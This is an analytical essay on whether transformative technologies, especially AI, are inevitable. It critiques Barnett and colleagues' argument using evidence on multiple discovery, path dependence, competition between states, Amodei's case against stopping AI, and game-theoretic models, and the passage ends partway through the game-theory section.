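# Can transformative technology be stopped? The inevitability argument and the case for accepting it

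## What does it mean to say that a technology cannot be stopped?

The inevitability thesis is the claim that people will develop a given technology whatever anyone now chooses, so opposition can at most delay it. It matters most for transformative technologies, which people expect to change economic, military or social life as much as the industrial revolution did. Writers in the twentieth century applied the thesis to the atomic bomb, and today the argument is mostly about artificial intelligence. Many who hold the thesis conclude from it that society should stop resisting the technology and adapt.

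Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, give the clearest recent statement of both the thesis and the conclusion. They argue that AI developers face a false choice between building agents that take over whole jobs and building tools that help the people who do them, because somebody will build the agents, which are worth more. They then extend the argument to technology in general. Humanity, they write, is less like a captain steering a ship than like a stream that runs down to the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way. They argue that people can ban some technologies and fund others, but that physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed roughly what humanity will build, in what order and in what way.

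Proponents of inevitability rely partly on the "tech tree", a term from strategy games for the way each invention depends on earlier ones, as the telescope depended on lens grinding. Inventors working independently often arrive at the same invention at about the same time. When Cortés met the Aztecs in 1519, after more than ten thousand years of separate development, they had irrigation, street grids, currency and a standing army, much as the Spanish did. Proponents also point to a record of failed restrictions. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored the printing press, but Protestantism grew anyway. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers carried the designs abroad. The United States classed strong encryption as a munition in the 1990s, but its restrictions collapsed within five years.

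They address two cases that seem to count against their claim. Nuclear power nearly came to an end in the United States, but coal, oil, gas and dams do much the same job, whereas nuclear weapons have no such substitute and many countries built them. They grant that human cloning is an apparent counterexample, but reply that it would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive edge, and that only about one generation has passed since it became feasible. By the end of the historical part, their claim has narrowed to something much weaker than a fixed course for civilisation. They conclude that prevention fails where a technology offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", and that even there delay or regulation may be possible.

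Barnett and colleagues finish by arguing that full automation is desirable as well as inevitable, and by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Their company, Mechanize, builds simulated workplaces in which AI models practise tasks and receive grades, and sells them to the leading AI labs. Its stated long-term goal is to automate all valuable work in the economy, so it sells part of what its founders call inevitable. Besiroglu was still at a nonprofit that studies the effects of AI when he announced the company. Fortune reported that the head of the campaign group PauseAI US called him a traitor and his move "the opposite of keeping the world safe from powerful AI". This doesn't refute the argument, since people with a financial stake in a forecast are sometimes right, and may have invested because they believed it. But the stake is a reason to examine closely how the founders move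 from forecasting automation to recruiting engineers.

### The argument in steps

Barnett and colleagues do not number their premises. Set out in order, the argument that they and many others make runs roughly like this:

1. Once its prerequisites exist, somebody will find out how to make the technology.
2. If the technology gives a large advantage, somebody will build it.
3. So opposition can only delay it.
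4. Delay costs more than it gains.
5. Effort spent on prevention would do more good if people spent it on adapting.
6. So people should accept the technology, or hasten it.

Steps 1 to 3 are forecasts, and steps 4 to 6 are judgements about what is worth doing. A person can accept all the forecasts and still reject all the judgements.

One of these forecasts can also be true while another is false. Barnett and colleagues themselves say that the means to clone humans exist and nobody has used them. And "somebody will build it" implies "opposition can only delay it" only if the builder would carry on against any opposition others could muster.

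The claim that people can only delay a technology does not imply that delay is not worth having. That conclusion needs a separate estimate, which compares what the technology would have done for people in the meantime with what they could learn or prepare in the time gained. Barnett and colleagues offer something like this estimate. Their reasons for haste are material abundance, cures that could lengthen billions of lives, and an end to chronic pain. The only reason for delay they consider is the wish to keep human labour relevant. Someone who also worried about accidents, or about who would own the machines, would weigh delay differently.

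Step 5 assumes that prevention and adaptation draw on the same money and people. Sometimes they do, but a rule that a product must pass safety tests before sale is both prevention and adaptation, because it slows the product down and helps people live with it.

The word "accept" in step 6 covers four different things: believing that the technology will come, adapting to it, ceasing to oppose it, and helping to build it. A good forecast supports believing and perhaps adapting, but it gives nobody a reason to help build the technology. To argue for hastening it, one also needs the premise that the technology would be good. Barnett and colleagues recognize this and argue for that premise separately. Once they have it, inevitability adds little to their case, because if full automation would be as good as they think, it would be worth building even if people could easily stop it.

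### What the word "inevitable" runs together

Much of the dispute comes from people using one word for several claims, some far bolder than others.

The claim that a technology cannot be stopped can confuse its invention, its deployment and its spread. In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) noted that Hero of Alexandria had a working steam engine in antiquity, long before anyone drove a mill with steam. His other example is the system of interchangeable parts, which appeared in France and then independently in England. It did not spread in either country, because the governments were not interested and the market gave no incentive. It succeeded in America, which had government support, expensive labour and no guild traditions. So a technology's invention may be almost certain while its spread depends on policy and wages. For most technologies, people care about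 the spread, although a weapon of mass destruction may matter even if it has only one user.

Saying that a technology cannot be stopped may mean that it will arrive soon, or only that it will arrive some day. *Technological inevitability* (2008), a short critique of determinist history, cites the water mill as a technology that did not fully develop in the ancient world. This is a weak counterexample, since water mills covered much of Europe in the Middle Ages, but it does show that the wait can last for centuries. A claim with no date is also very hard to test. Barnett and colleagues do not say how many generations without human cloning would count against inevitability, if one is too few.

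The same critique cites Betamax, the videocassette format that lost to VHS. This example confuses a technology arriving in some form with its arriving in a particular form, since home video recording arrived even though Betamax failed. Barnett and colleagues open with a strong claim about form. They predict AI that replaces workers, while others hope for AI that assists them. Their argument is about scale. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to clean each room, whereas a manufacturer could make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. That is an advantage wherever the robots are good and cheap enough, but it doesn't settle who may run them, under what licence, or who pays when one breaks something.

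Last, a technology may be unavoidable for any single actor even if all of them together could avoid it. Barnett and colleagues write that the only real choice is whether to hasten the revolution "ourselves" or to wait for others to start it. That is plausible for a small company, which cannot halt an industry by staying out of it. Elsewhere in the essay, though, they write that humanity has no choice, and humanity has no rivals to wait for. Competitive pressure, the penalty that rivals impose on a firm or state that declines a useful technology, binds each party only as long as some of the others go ahead. One firm's inability to stop the industry does not show that they couldn't all hold back at once, which depends on whether they could reach an agreement and enforce it.

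In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) carefully states the most minimal of these claims, that people will obtain certain capabilities at some time, by some route. His technological completion conjecture holds that, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. He argues that funding decisions affect when people obtain these capabilities, but not whether they do. If one line of research gets little funding, general improvements in instruments and understanding will eventually make it so easy that "even a tiny effort will succeed", or will open an indirect route to the same capability.

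Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be consistent with physics yet stay out of reach however long people worked at it. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even as research continued everywhere else. Anyone who wants to stop a single technology for good is hoping for the second possibility, which Bostrom leaves open. The conjecture also applies only if research continues, and research might effectively cease before every possible capability is obtained.

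The conjecture gives no dates. Bostrom notes that it is compatible with a re-run of history in which the Industrial Revolution never happens and inventions trickle in slowly instead. Obtaining a capability also does not mean that anyone will use it, and the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive and on the laws and customs in place at the time. So someone could accept the whole conjecture and still think that most of what people fight over is undecided. Bostrom avoids the word "progress" because he does not take more capability to be better by definition.

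### Where the idea comes from

Technological determinism is the family of views on which technology develops by its own logic, shapes society more than society shapes it, or both. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the modern debate to Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives a society of feudal lords and the steam-mill one of industrial capitalists. That remark concerns the effect of machines on society. Scholars still dispute whether Marx also thought that machines develop by their own logic, and only that claim bears directly on whether anyone can stop them. Early in the twentieth century the American economist Thorstein Veblen added a feedback loop, in which working with machines bred rational habits of thought and those habits stimulated the growth of modern science. The French social theorist Jacques Ellul wrote of *la technique*, the rule of whatever method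 works best. He thought that people do choose, but under a pressure that leaves one acceptable answer. He quoted Jacques Soustelle's remark that since the atomic bomb was possible, it was necessary.

Heilbroner revived the question among historians in 1967 by claiming that technical development follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance". His evidence was that inventions often come simultaneously, that technology makes no sudden leaps, and that experts can predict its general direction decades ahead. He thought this made the case only plausible. On the social effects of machines, he recommended a "soft determinism" in which society and technology act on each other. People who use the inevitability argument tend to leave out his conclusion that technology seems an outside force in a particular historical period, when markets and science have set technical change loose and the institutions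 that might guide it are still rudimentary. On this account, whether technology can be stopped depends on institutions, which people can change. Langdon Winner, a political theorist, took up the theme of technology out of control in the 1970s. The historians and sociologists who followed studied how particular machines came about and found rival visions and dead ends. They found that the shape of the bicycle, for example, was not predetermined, and they made "determinist" a term of abuse.

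Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who went on to lead frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, thought the critics had dismissed too much. His 2015 typology, which he discussed in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, separates claims that they had lumped together. "Technological politics" means that people build their aims into things, as the planners of Paris did with straight boulevards that let cavalry reach a riot. "Technological momentum" means that a system is hard to leave once it is in place, as with American cities laid out for the car. A third claim, which Dafoe takes from Winner, is that nobody directs the course of technology and each invention changes history in ways no one planned. The most ambitious claims concern patterns over centuries, which Dafoe explains by military and economic competition.

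Of these, only the claim about long-run competition gives the inevitability thesis much help. Momentum arguably tells against it, because it implies that a technology is easiest to stop early, before anyone has sunk money into it. (Dafoe himself suspects that people overstate momentum, and that the winning path was usually the more viable one from the start.)

Dafoe also explains why the two camps talk past each other. Researchers who study technology at close range tend to find choices, while those who study it over centuries tend to find patterns. He compares them to scientists of waves. Some study wind, others study thrown stones, and a crank insists that the height of the water follows the Moon. All of them are right, but the crank is describing the tide and the others are describing ripples. The analogy is good, but it also shows why long patterns are hard to apply to a present dispute.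 A legislature deciding whether to license something for the next ten years is concerned with the short-term changes that the ripples represent.

### The positions people hold now

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, distinguish people who think that advanced AI will inevitably transform society from those who think it merely likely. They put Bostrom in the second group. They trace the stronger view to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist who wrote in 1983 that a runaway technological transformation was more certain than how it would come about. Sam Altman of OpenAI, who forecasts a future both "unimaginably great" and "unstoppable", also holds the stronger view, as do Barnett and colleagues. Altman and the founders of Mechanize welcome the technology too. Fisher and Severini object that such confidence rests on beliefs about how history works, on which engineers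 have no special authority.

Others think the technology is inevitable but can be steered. Dafoe argues that reformers do better to seek changes that structural pressures will not oppose. For example, they could develop a safety technology earlier than it would otherwise arrive, as if someone had invented the seatbelt before the car. He acknowledges that this is difficult, because the reformer has to spot two workable paths that others have missed and foresee where each one leads.

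On a third view, people can stop a technology if they accept the loss of its benefits, the burden of enforcement, and the risk that a rival will carry on. The historian Alex Roland holds that technology only opens a door, which people need not go through. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, infers that people choose twice, once when they invent a technology and again when they adopt it. Dafoe replies that competition forces them through the door. Jedlička also objects that many forecasts of AI show a society sliding towards disaster with no meaningful opposition, although past technologies give every reason to expect some.

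Some critics see the claim of inevitability as a way of ending debate rather than as a forecast. Dotson (2015, *Engaging Science, Technology, and Society*) stresses the antidemocratic slant of determinism and asks how citizens come to believe that certain technologies are obligatory. Dafoe reports the same criticism of talk about human-level AI, which is that if everyone speaks of it as simply on its way, citizens lose the power to imagine it otherwise. He answers that reformers with a naive picture of what is possible will waste their effort. Both points can hold, because a forecast can be true and still be used to silence people. Critics who prove that a speaker is using a forecast this way still have to find out whether it is true.

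## Do inventions arrive in an order that nobody chooses?

The first step of the argument is that once a technology's prerequisites exist, somebody will work out how to make it. People who believe this usually start from the tech tree, in which each invention depends on earlier ones. These dependencies determine less of the order than they seem to. If ten inventions all need electricity but not each other, people could make them in any of about 3.6 million orders, or make six and never think of the other four. A proponent who wants to show that the light bulb had to follow electricity, and not just that electricity had to come first, needs evidence that people soon find what has become possible.

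That evidence is multiple discovery, in which two or more people independently make the same discovery or invention at about the same time. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 cases, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). Barnett and colleagues give three examples from industry. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each worked out how to extract aluminium by passing an electric current through its oxide dissolved in molten cryolite, a method smelters still use. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain reportedly ran their first jet engines a month apart in 1937. On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a preliminary notice for an almost identical design.

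In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that multiples, discoveries made independently by more than one scientist, are the normal pattern in science and that discoveries made only once need explaining. According to the historian John Hedley Brooke, Merton thought these single discoveries were really multiples that someone had forestalled. Once one scientist publishes, the others drop the problem, so the record names only one discoverer even if five people were working on it. Merton's evidence was that scientists care so much about being first, which would make little sense if they didn't expect someone else to make the same discovery.

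Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, argued that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and when enough investigators have turned their attention to the problem, because of social needs or developments within science. People who quote him tend to mention only the first condition. Hall and Héroult had the same chemistry and new dynamos, and industry in both countries wanted cheap aluminium. Their coincidence is good evidence that the process didn't depend on either man, but much weaker evidence about whether it depended on the dynamos or the demand, because both men shared them.

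### What chance alone would produce

Multiples would also turn up if discovery were largely a matter of luck. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price pictured a thousand blindfolded men reaching into a tree with a thousand ripe apples on it. Some apples get one hand, some get several, and a good many get none. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton later developed the statistics. Suppose that each findable thing attracts on average μ independent discoveries in some period, and that they fall at random. The chance that a given thing attracts exactly k of them then follows the Poisson distribution:

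P(k) = μᵏ e^(−μ) / k!

With a mean of 1, the chance of no discovery is e^(−1), or 37%. The chance of exactly one is also 37%, which leaves 26% for two or more.

| Mean discoveries per findable thing | Not found in the period | Found once | Found more than once | Multiples as a share of everything found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 5% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% | 69% |
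| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |

A long list of multiples is compatible with a great many missed discoveries. In the row for a mean of 1, 42% of known discoveries are multiples, yet more than a third of what people could have found remains unfound. A historian who saw only the known discoveries might well conclude that discovery is close to certain. A higher mean does help the determinist. At a mean of 3, people miss only 5% of possible discoveries, but then 84% of known discoveries should be multiples, apart from any that publication prevented. Waiting has the same effect as a higher mean. Three periods at a mean of 1 leave the same 5% unfound as one period at a mean of 3, so the model also implies that people will eventually find nearly everything if they keep looking at the same rate.

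### How common multiples are

Lists such as Ogburn and Thomas's can't show which row of the table is closest to the truth, because their compilers went looking for multiples. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* gathers studies that tried to count properly. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said somebody had beaten them to their current project. If respondents were on average halfway through, the risk for a whole project was roughly 2.5%. A later study used the database where structural biologists deposit protein structures before publication, which made it possible to identify teams that had unknowingly worked on the same protein. It found independent discovery for 2.9% of proteins, which puts both studies' figures in the top row.

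Clancy then asks what would have happened if the first discoverer had given up. If the chance that somebody else publishes the idea stays at 2–3% a year, the chance that nobody does so within twenty years is between 54% and 67%. He acknowledges that the yearly chance may rise or fall as knowledge accumulates, and that it varies between ideas. In the protein data, the most popular cluster attracted almost fifty times as many submissions as the typical one. For an idea whose importance people can see in advance, the yearly chance might be more like 10%, which would leave only 12% of such ideas unpublished after twenty years.

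For *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), Brian Potter took about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and searched for rivals to each. He found that 105 had at least one rival description or attempt that could plausibly have worked, and that 72 had more than one success or near-success. Seven men in four countries, for example, independently invented stainless steel. The rate of multiple invention varied little between types of invention and showed no clear trend over time.

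In the chance model, Potter's share of 72 in 190 corresponds to a mean of about 0.9, with roughly 41% of findable things missed in the period. The looser count of 105 corresponds to a mean of about 1.4, with 24% missed. The exact figures deserve little weight because publication hides some would-be multiples and copying creates false ones, as when Thomas Hancock developed his process for vulcanising rubber after studying a sample of Charles Goodyear's. Still, even among famous inventions, multiples are no more common than a model with many misses would predict.

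Clancy concludes that the main trunk of knowledge is robust but its branches and twigs are not, and that the fragile discoveries are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. Potter doubts that this fragility matters much, because his list includes such inventions and still has a high rate of multiples. But his list can include only inventions that somebody made, not those that everybody missed.

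The largest statistical test, Li, Lin and Wu's *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025), found evidence against a simple Poisson model. They examined 12,564 highly cited papers that had displaced their own most-cited reference, meaning that later researchers cited the new paper and stopped citing the old one. They counted papers that displaced the same predecessor as multiple discoveries. The distribution had a long tail, with a few problems attracting far more discoverers than a Poisson model predicts. Merton's 264 cases, Simonton's 1,434 and 880 from the protein database followed the same pattern. Li and colleagues conclude that Merton's mathematics was wrong but that he was right to call discoveries inevitable.

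The second half of that conclusion doesn't follow. None of the four datasets records what nobody found. If some ideas attract far more seekers than others, people also miss more ideas overall. Suppose half of all findable things are found 0.2 times on average and the other half 1.8 times. The overall average is still 1, but people miss 49% of them instead of 37%.

The index has problems too. According to *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025), a single missing citation can swing it from one extreme to the other, and it can miss simultaneous discoveries when one of the papers cites the other. Some of the multiples also may not be independent. Li and colleagues count Franklin and Gosling's 1953 paper on DNA as independent of Watson and Crick's, although Watson had seen one of Franklin's X-ray photographs before he and Crick built their model.

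### Inventions that came late

European craftsmen were making spectacles by about 1300, but historians know of no working telescope before 1608, when two Dutchmen separately applied for patents on one within weeks of each other. A determinist can explain the three-century gap by saying that the earlier lenses were too crude, which may well be true. But anyone who explains every such gap by finding a new missing prerequisite has made the first step of the inevitability argument true by definition.

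Crawford (2022), in *When should we be surprised that an invention took "so long"?*, reasonably argues that a delay needs no special explanation if the invention was not yet technically possible or had no market. Several delays seem to meet neither condition. Maas (2022), in *Paths Untaken*, cites the flying shuttle, which lets a weaver send the thread across the loom by pulling a cord. It appeared in 1733, after some five thousand years of weaving. It needs little more than wood and string, and cloth has always had buyers.

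In Maas's other case, nobody in England pursued mechanised sawmills for centuries, though they would have been profitable, because inventors and investors wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The mistake delayed adoption in England but not the invention itself, since the Dutch were sawing timber by windmill from the 1590s.

Penicillin is the case with the most obvious demand. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould was killing his bacteria. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, notes that nobody made a serious, high-effort attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, although about 300,000 Americans died of bacterial illnesses in 1930 alone. People had also noticed similar effects of moulds and plants many times over thousands of years, but had done so little with them that Fleming's observation counted as new. Grace infers that economic forces are weaker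 than people think. The delay was partly technical, since chemists who tried to purify penicillin in the early 1930s found it unstable and gave up. Even so, a serious attempt could probably have begun sooner.

All these inventions eventually arrived, as determinists will point out, but that is true of any list of late inventions, because nobody can list the ones people haven't thought of yet.

### Did separate civilisations converge?

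Societies that had no contact with each other are close to separate runs of history. Farming is the best evidence that such societies converge on the same inventions. People in the Near East, China, Mesoamerica and the Andes independently began to domesticate plants, all within several thousand years of the end of the last ice age, and cities and states followed in each region. Barnett and colleagues infer that the problems societies face often have only one efficient solution, much as vertebrates and octopuses separately evolved camera-like eyes.

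Some of their examples are weaker than they look. They write that both the Aztecs and the Spanish used zero and wove cotton, but the Spanish had invented neither practice. Zero reached Spain from India through Arab mathematicians, and cotton also came from Asia. Most of what Spain had in 1519 was shared across Eurasia and North Africa, so the comparison is really between the histories of the Old World and the New. Egypt and Mesopotamia are not clearly independent cases either, because they traded with each other, and scholars dispute whether the Egyptians took the idea of writing from Mesopotamia.

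Barnett and colleagues also list the wheel among the things that distant civilisations developed independently. Mesoamerican potters put wheels on small clay animals, but archaeologists have found no carts there. This is probably largely because the region had no oxen or horses to pull them, although a wheelbarrow doesn't need an animal. The Incas are even harder to fit into a fixed sequence. They governed an empire of perhaps ten million people without iron, wheeled transport or a conventional writing system, and kept their records on knotted cords.

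The timing also varied. People were writing in Mesopotamia by about 3200 BC, but in Mesoamerica only roughly two thousand or more years later. So the New World evidence supports the claim that large settled societies will find ways to farm, build, govern and keep records, but not Barnett and colleagues' stronger claim that the sequence of inventions is largely fixed.

### Path dependence

An outcome is path-dependent when it depends on early events that could easily have gone differently. A simple model is an urn that holds one red ball and one white. Somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this thousands of times. The proportion of red balls soon settles, but it may settle anywhere between zero and one, depending mostly on the first few draws. Technologies can behave like this when repair shops, trained workers and suppliers gather around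 whichever one is ahead, so that each user makes the next more likely.

Cars may be an example. Maas notes that electric cars held an equal share of the American market in the 1900s. He says they then declined because buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. Range presumably mattered too, since a weak battery rules out touring. People went on to build roads and filling stations for petrol cars and spent a century improving the engine.

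The "hardware lottery" is the same effect in research, where ideas succeed if they happen to suit the machines already available. Maas suggests that it may have delayed neural networks, the basis of today's AI, by decades, because early money and attention went to a rival approach, programming computers with explicit symbols and rules.

Barnett and colleagues offer GPT-4 as an example of how promptly invention follows its prerequisites. They estimate from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. But decisions about chips and research funding determined when that computing power would exist. Nvidia, for instance, built its early graphics chips largely for video games, and researchers later found that they suited neural networks. The two-year gap leaves out those earlier decisions and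 measures only how fast OpenAI used the hardware once it existed.

A determinist could answer that film studios, weather forecasters and weapons laboratories also wanted fast parallel computing, so somebody would have paid for it even if nobody had played video games. That is plausible, since a prerequisite with many separate buyers is less likely to go unfunded than one with a single patron. But the determinist has to show this for each prerequisite, and some have had only one serious patron for years.

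### The same destination by a different road?

The best determinist reply is that contingency affects when a technology arrives and its details, but not whether it arrives. England did eventually get sawmills, and electric cars came back. The chance model also supports this reply, provided that people keep searching.

Wars and blockades allow a partial test, because they separate groups of scientists who start from the same knowledge. Clancy describes a study of the First World War, which found that the share of citations to enemy papers fell by 85% and the two sides' research topics grew further apart each year. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians built up whole subfields that Americans barely worked on. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for twenty years when he learned from a Soviet colleague that the Soviets had done a lot of work on such problems.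 Yet both blocs built reactors, rockets and hydrogen bombs (with some help from spies), which fits Clancy's picture of a sturdy trunk and fragile branches.

As a sharper test, he proposes counting how many of the hundred most-cited Soviet mathematics papers that never reached the West had a Western counterpart. If nearly all did, rivals make the same important discoveries even when they cannot read each other's work. In a second test, proponents could list technologies that are already possible and useful but unbuilt, set a date for each, and count how many are built by then. Without dates, no result could disprove the claim that a technology will come eventually.

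Critics of Barnett and colleagues have gone further and argued that history diverges, with small differences adding up over many moments and pushing possible futures ever further apart. Their main argument is that influence follows a power law, so a few people and moments matter enormously and most hardly matter. Their favourite example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm and did not report it as an attack. They also point to movable type, which Chinese printers had centuries before Gutenberg but which transformed Europe first, partly because an alphabet needs far fewer pieces of type than Chinese characters do.

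Petrov's decision may have saved civilisation, but we can learn little from it about the order of inventions, except that research has to survive for the order to continue. Small disturbances can shrink, as in multiple discovery, where another inventor fills the gap when one drops out, or grow, as in path dependence. The power law matters because many small accidents tend to cancel out, but one enormous accident has nothing to cancel it. A defender of convergence has replied that movable type proves the opposite point, since China and Europe both ended up with digital typography that handles either script. That is partly fair, but the two had several centuries of different history before they reached the same technology.

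Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, accepts a good deal of determinism but argues that knowing only the destination leaves out nearly everything that matters to the people living through the change. Keller answers Barnett and colleagues' image of a stream bound for the valley floor by pointing out that plenty of the world's water is in lakes and glaciers, some of it miles above the sea, and that some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years. Keller's comparison with the British Empire is more useful. The colonies were always going to become independent, but the United States fought for it, Canada and Australia gained it gradually, and in India the change displaced millions and killed hundreds of thousands.

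The first step of the argument is strongest for a technology like advanced AI, because its value is obvious to governments and investors and so draws many people to search for it independently. But Merton's second condition still applies. The discovery is close to certain only while enough people keep looking, and they need money, machines and permission to do so.

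## Does competition force someone to build it?

The second step of the argument is that somebody will build any technology that gives a large advantage. The usual reason given is that a firm or state that declines to build it may lose customers or territory to its rivals.

### Selection among societies

Dafoe has worked out this claim in the most detail, under the name "military–economic adaptationism". The process resembles natural selection. Many societies live in different ways and choose their tools for reasons such as religion or politics. One of them adopts a tool that makes it richer or better armed. The others can ignore the tool for a while, but all of them need land, trade and capital. Eventually they come into contact, and the societies without the tool must either adopt it or lose resources to those that have it. After this has happened enough times, most of the surviving societies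 use the tool, whether or not they wanted it.

A technology can usually spread without conquest, because governments see the danger coming and adopt it in advance. Dafoe compares this to aircraft designers testing a wing in a wind tunnel instead of waiting for a plane to crash. The comparison is fair, but adoption in advance makes the theory harder to test, because a government that adopts a technology out of fear can look just like one that adopts it because a country it admires did so first.

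Dafoe's main case, which he described to 80,000 Hours, is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early seventeenth century, gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns. This worked for about two hundred years, though Dafoe goes too far when he says Japan lost the technology, since Japanese gunsmiths kept making some matchlocks. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships, demonstrated his cannon, and promised to come back with more ships. Fifteen years of upheaval ended in the Meiji Restoration, and the new government sent people abroad to learn Western industry.

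Competition did override Japan's choice, but only after two centuries, so Japan was able to resist the pressure for a long time. Geography helped, because an island is hard to invade. Dafoe's other example is British electricity, which local power stations supplied until the disadvantages of doing without a national system became too great. He dates the change to the Second World War, but Britain started building its national grid in the 1920s, so ordinary economic pressure had probably driven much of the change before the war.

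The mechanism works on many societies over long periods, so it is little help in predicting what any one country will do in the next ten years. Dafoe also grants that military competition has declined a lot in modern times, though he thinks fear of falling behind an adversary still influences domestic politics.

Competitive pressure also has to come from somebody who already has the technology. Perry's steamships explain why Japan industrialised, but not why anyone built the first steamship. Fear that a rival might build a technology can also push someone to build it, but the argument then depends on whether that fear is justified, or at least widely shared.

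Finally, selection favours tools that benefit the societies using them. Dafoe's thesis placed environmental selection above military and economic competition, because a society can defeat all its neighbours and still ruin the land it lives on. That kind of selection works only if other societies survive to replace the ruined one, so it offers no protection against a technology that could destroy all of them at once.

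### Does rivalry speed up adoption?

In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad tested part of this mechanism statistically. They argue that powerful domestic groups, such as the industries a new technology would replace, nearly always oppose it, and that governments overrule these groups when they feel threatened from abroad. If so, technology should spread faster when the world is more competitive.

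They followed twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. For each country and year they measured the growth in units per person, such as kilometres of railway. To measure rivalry they used an index of how unevenly states share the world's power. Each state i has a share πᵢ, which averages its shares of population, urban population, soldiers, military spending, iron and steel production, and energy use. With n states, the index is:

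concentration = √[(Σπᵢ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

The power concentration score equals 0 if all states are equally powerful and 1 if one state has all the power. Milner and Solstad treat a low score as a sign of fierce competition and show that wars and military disputes were more common when it was low.

On average, use of a technology grew by 4.26% a year. When concentration was one standard deviation below its mean, the expected rate rose to 5.6%, nearly a third higher. Changes in concentration helped predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse. When Milner and Solstad dropped televisions and cash machines, which are of little use against a foreign threat, the relationship became about 20% stronger.

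They illustrate the mechanism with Sweden's railways. The Swedish parliament had rejected proposals to fund railways for more than twenty-five years when the Crimean War broke out in 1853. Parliament soon approved large public investment, and a leading supporter compared railways to fortifications. The Swedes had known for some time that trains could carry troops, but they had become more worried about defence.

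The statistical evidence is weaker than the size of the dataset suggests. The main analysis has 82,567 observations, but every country has the same concentration score in a given year, so there are fewer than two hundred separate scores. Milner and Solstad found the same pattern in 188 yearly averages. But concentration and adoption both rose and fell over long periods, and something else that moved with them, such as the openness of world trade, could explain part of the result.

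The choice of technologies is a bigger problem for the inevitability thesis. All twenty spread widely, so the data can't show how often competition failed to make countries adopt something. The study is also mainly about adoption, and Milner and Solstad found no link between concentration and the pace of invention for these twenty technologies. Their work is good evidence that rivalry helps existing technologies spread faster, but it doesn't show that rivalry makes somebody build a new one.

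### Amodei's version of the argument

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei applies the argument from competition to AI. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies competing to build it. He spends most of the essay warning about AI's dangers, including systems that escape human control, biological terrorism and permanent dictatorship, but he still calls the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable".

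He argues that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that the technology almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power, and that it was probably inevitable once people had invented the transistor. If one company declined to build it, others would build it nearly as fast. If all the companies in democratic countries stopped, whether by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would keep going. He doesn't see how anyone could persuade them to stop, because the technology is so valuable and nobody has a way to enforce a halt.

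Amodei does think a slight slowdown is possible. Democracies could deny autocracies advanced chips and the machines that make them, which would set the autocracies back a few years. The democracies could then use some of that lead to build AI more carefully, under laws that bind all their companies. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published later in 2026, he also called for compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models and for a government power to block or reverse their release, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. He allowed that AI might eventually need stricter rules if it came to resemble nuclear weapons material more than aircraft.

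His plan to withhold chips is hard to reconcile with his claim that data and a simple formula are nearly enough to build AI. If they were, withholding chips would slow nobody down. The plan would work only because few companies can make advanced chips, so AI has at least one prerequisite that governments can control. His argument therefore relies mainly on his claim that authoritarian governments would carry on whatever the democracies did. He may be right, but that depends on what those governments want and what they believe about the technology.

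### Three games

Game theory lets us state exactly what they would have to want. Suppose two states each choose whether to build a technology or refrain. The table gives one state's payoffs, and the other faces the same choices and payoffs.

| Game | Both refrain | It builds alone | Only its rival builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Assurance game | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
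| Self-harm game | 4 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by building, no matter what its rival does. Building gets it 5 instead of 4 if the rival refrains, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival builds. So both states build and get 1 each, although each would have got 4 if neither had built. A promise to refrain doesn't help by itself, because each state gains by breaking it.

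The assurance game differs only in that building alone is worth 3, perhaps because the technology is expensive or dangerous even for the winner. Each state now wants to do whatever the other does. If the rival refrains with probability p, refraining is worth 4p on average and building is worth 3p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 2p. Refraining is therefore at least as good as building when p is at least one half.

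So two governments that would both prefer a world without the technology may still build it because each doubts the other. The more a state stands to lose by refraining alone, the more trust it needs. If its payoff for refraining alone were −4 instead of 0, it would need to be at least five-sixths sure that its rival would also refrain.

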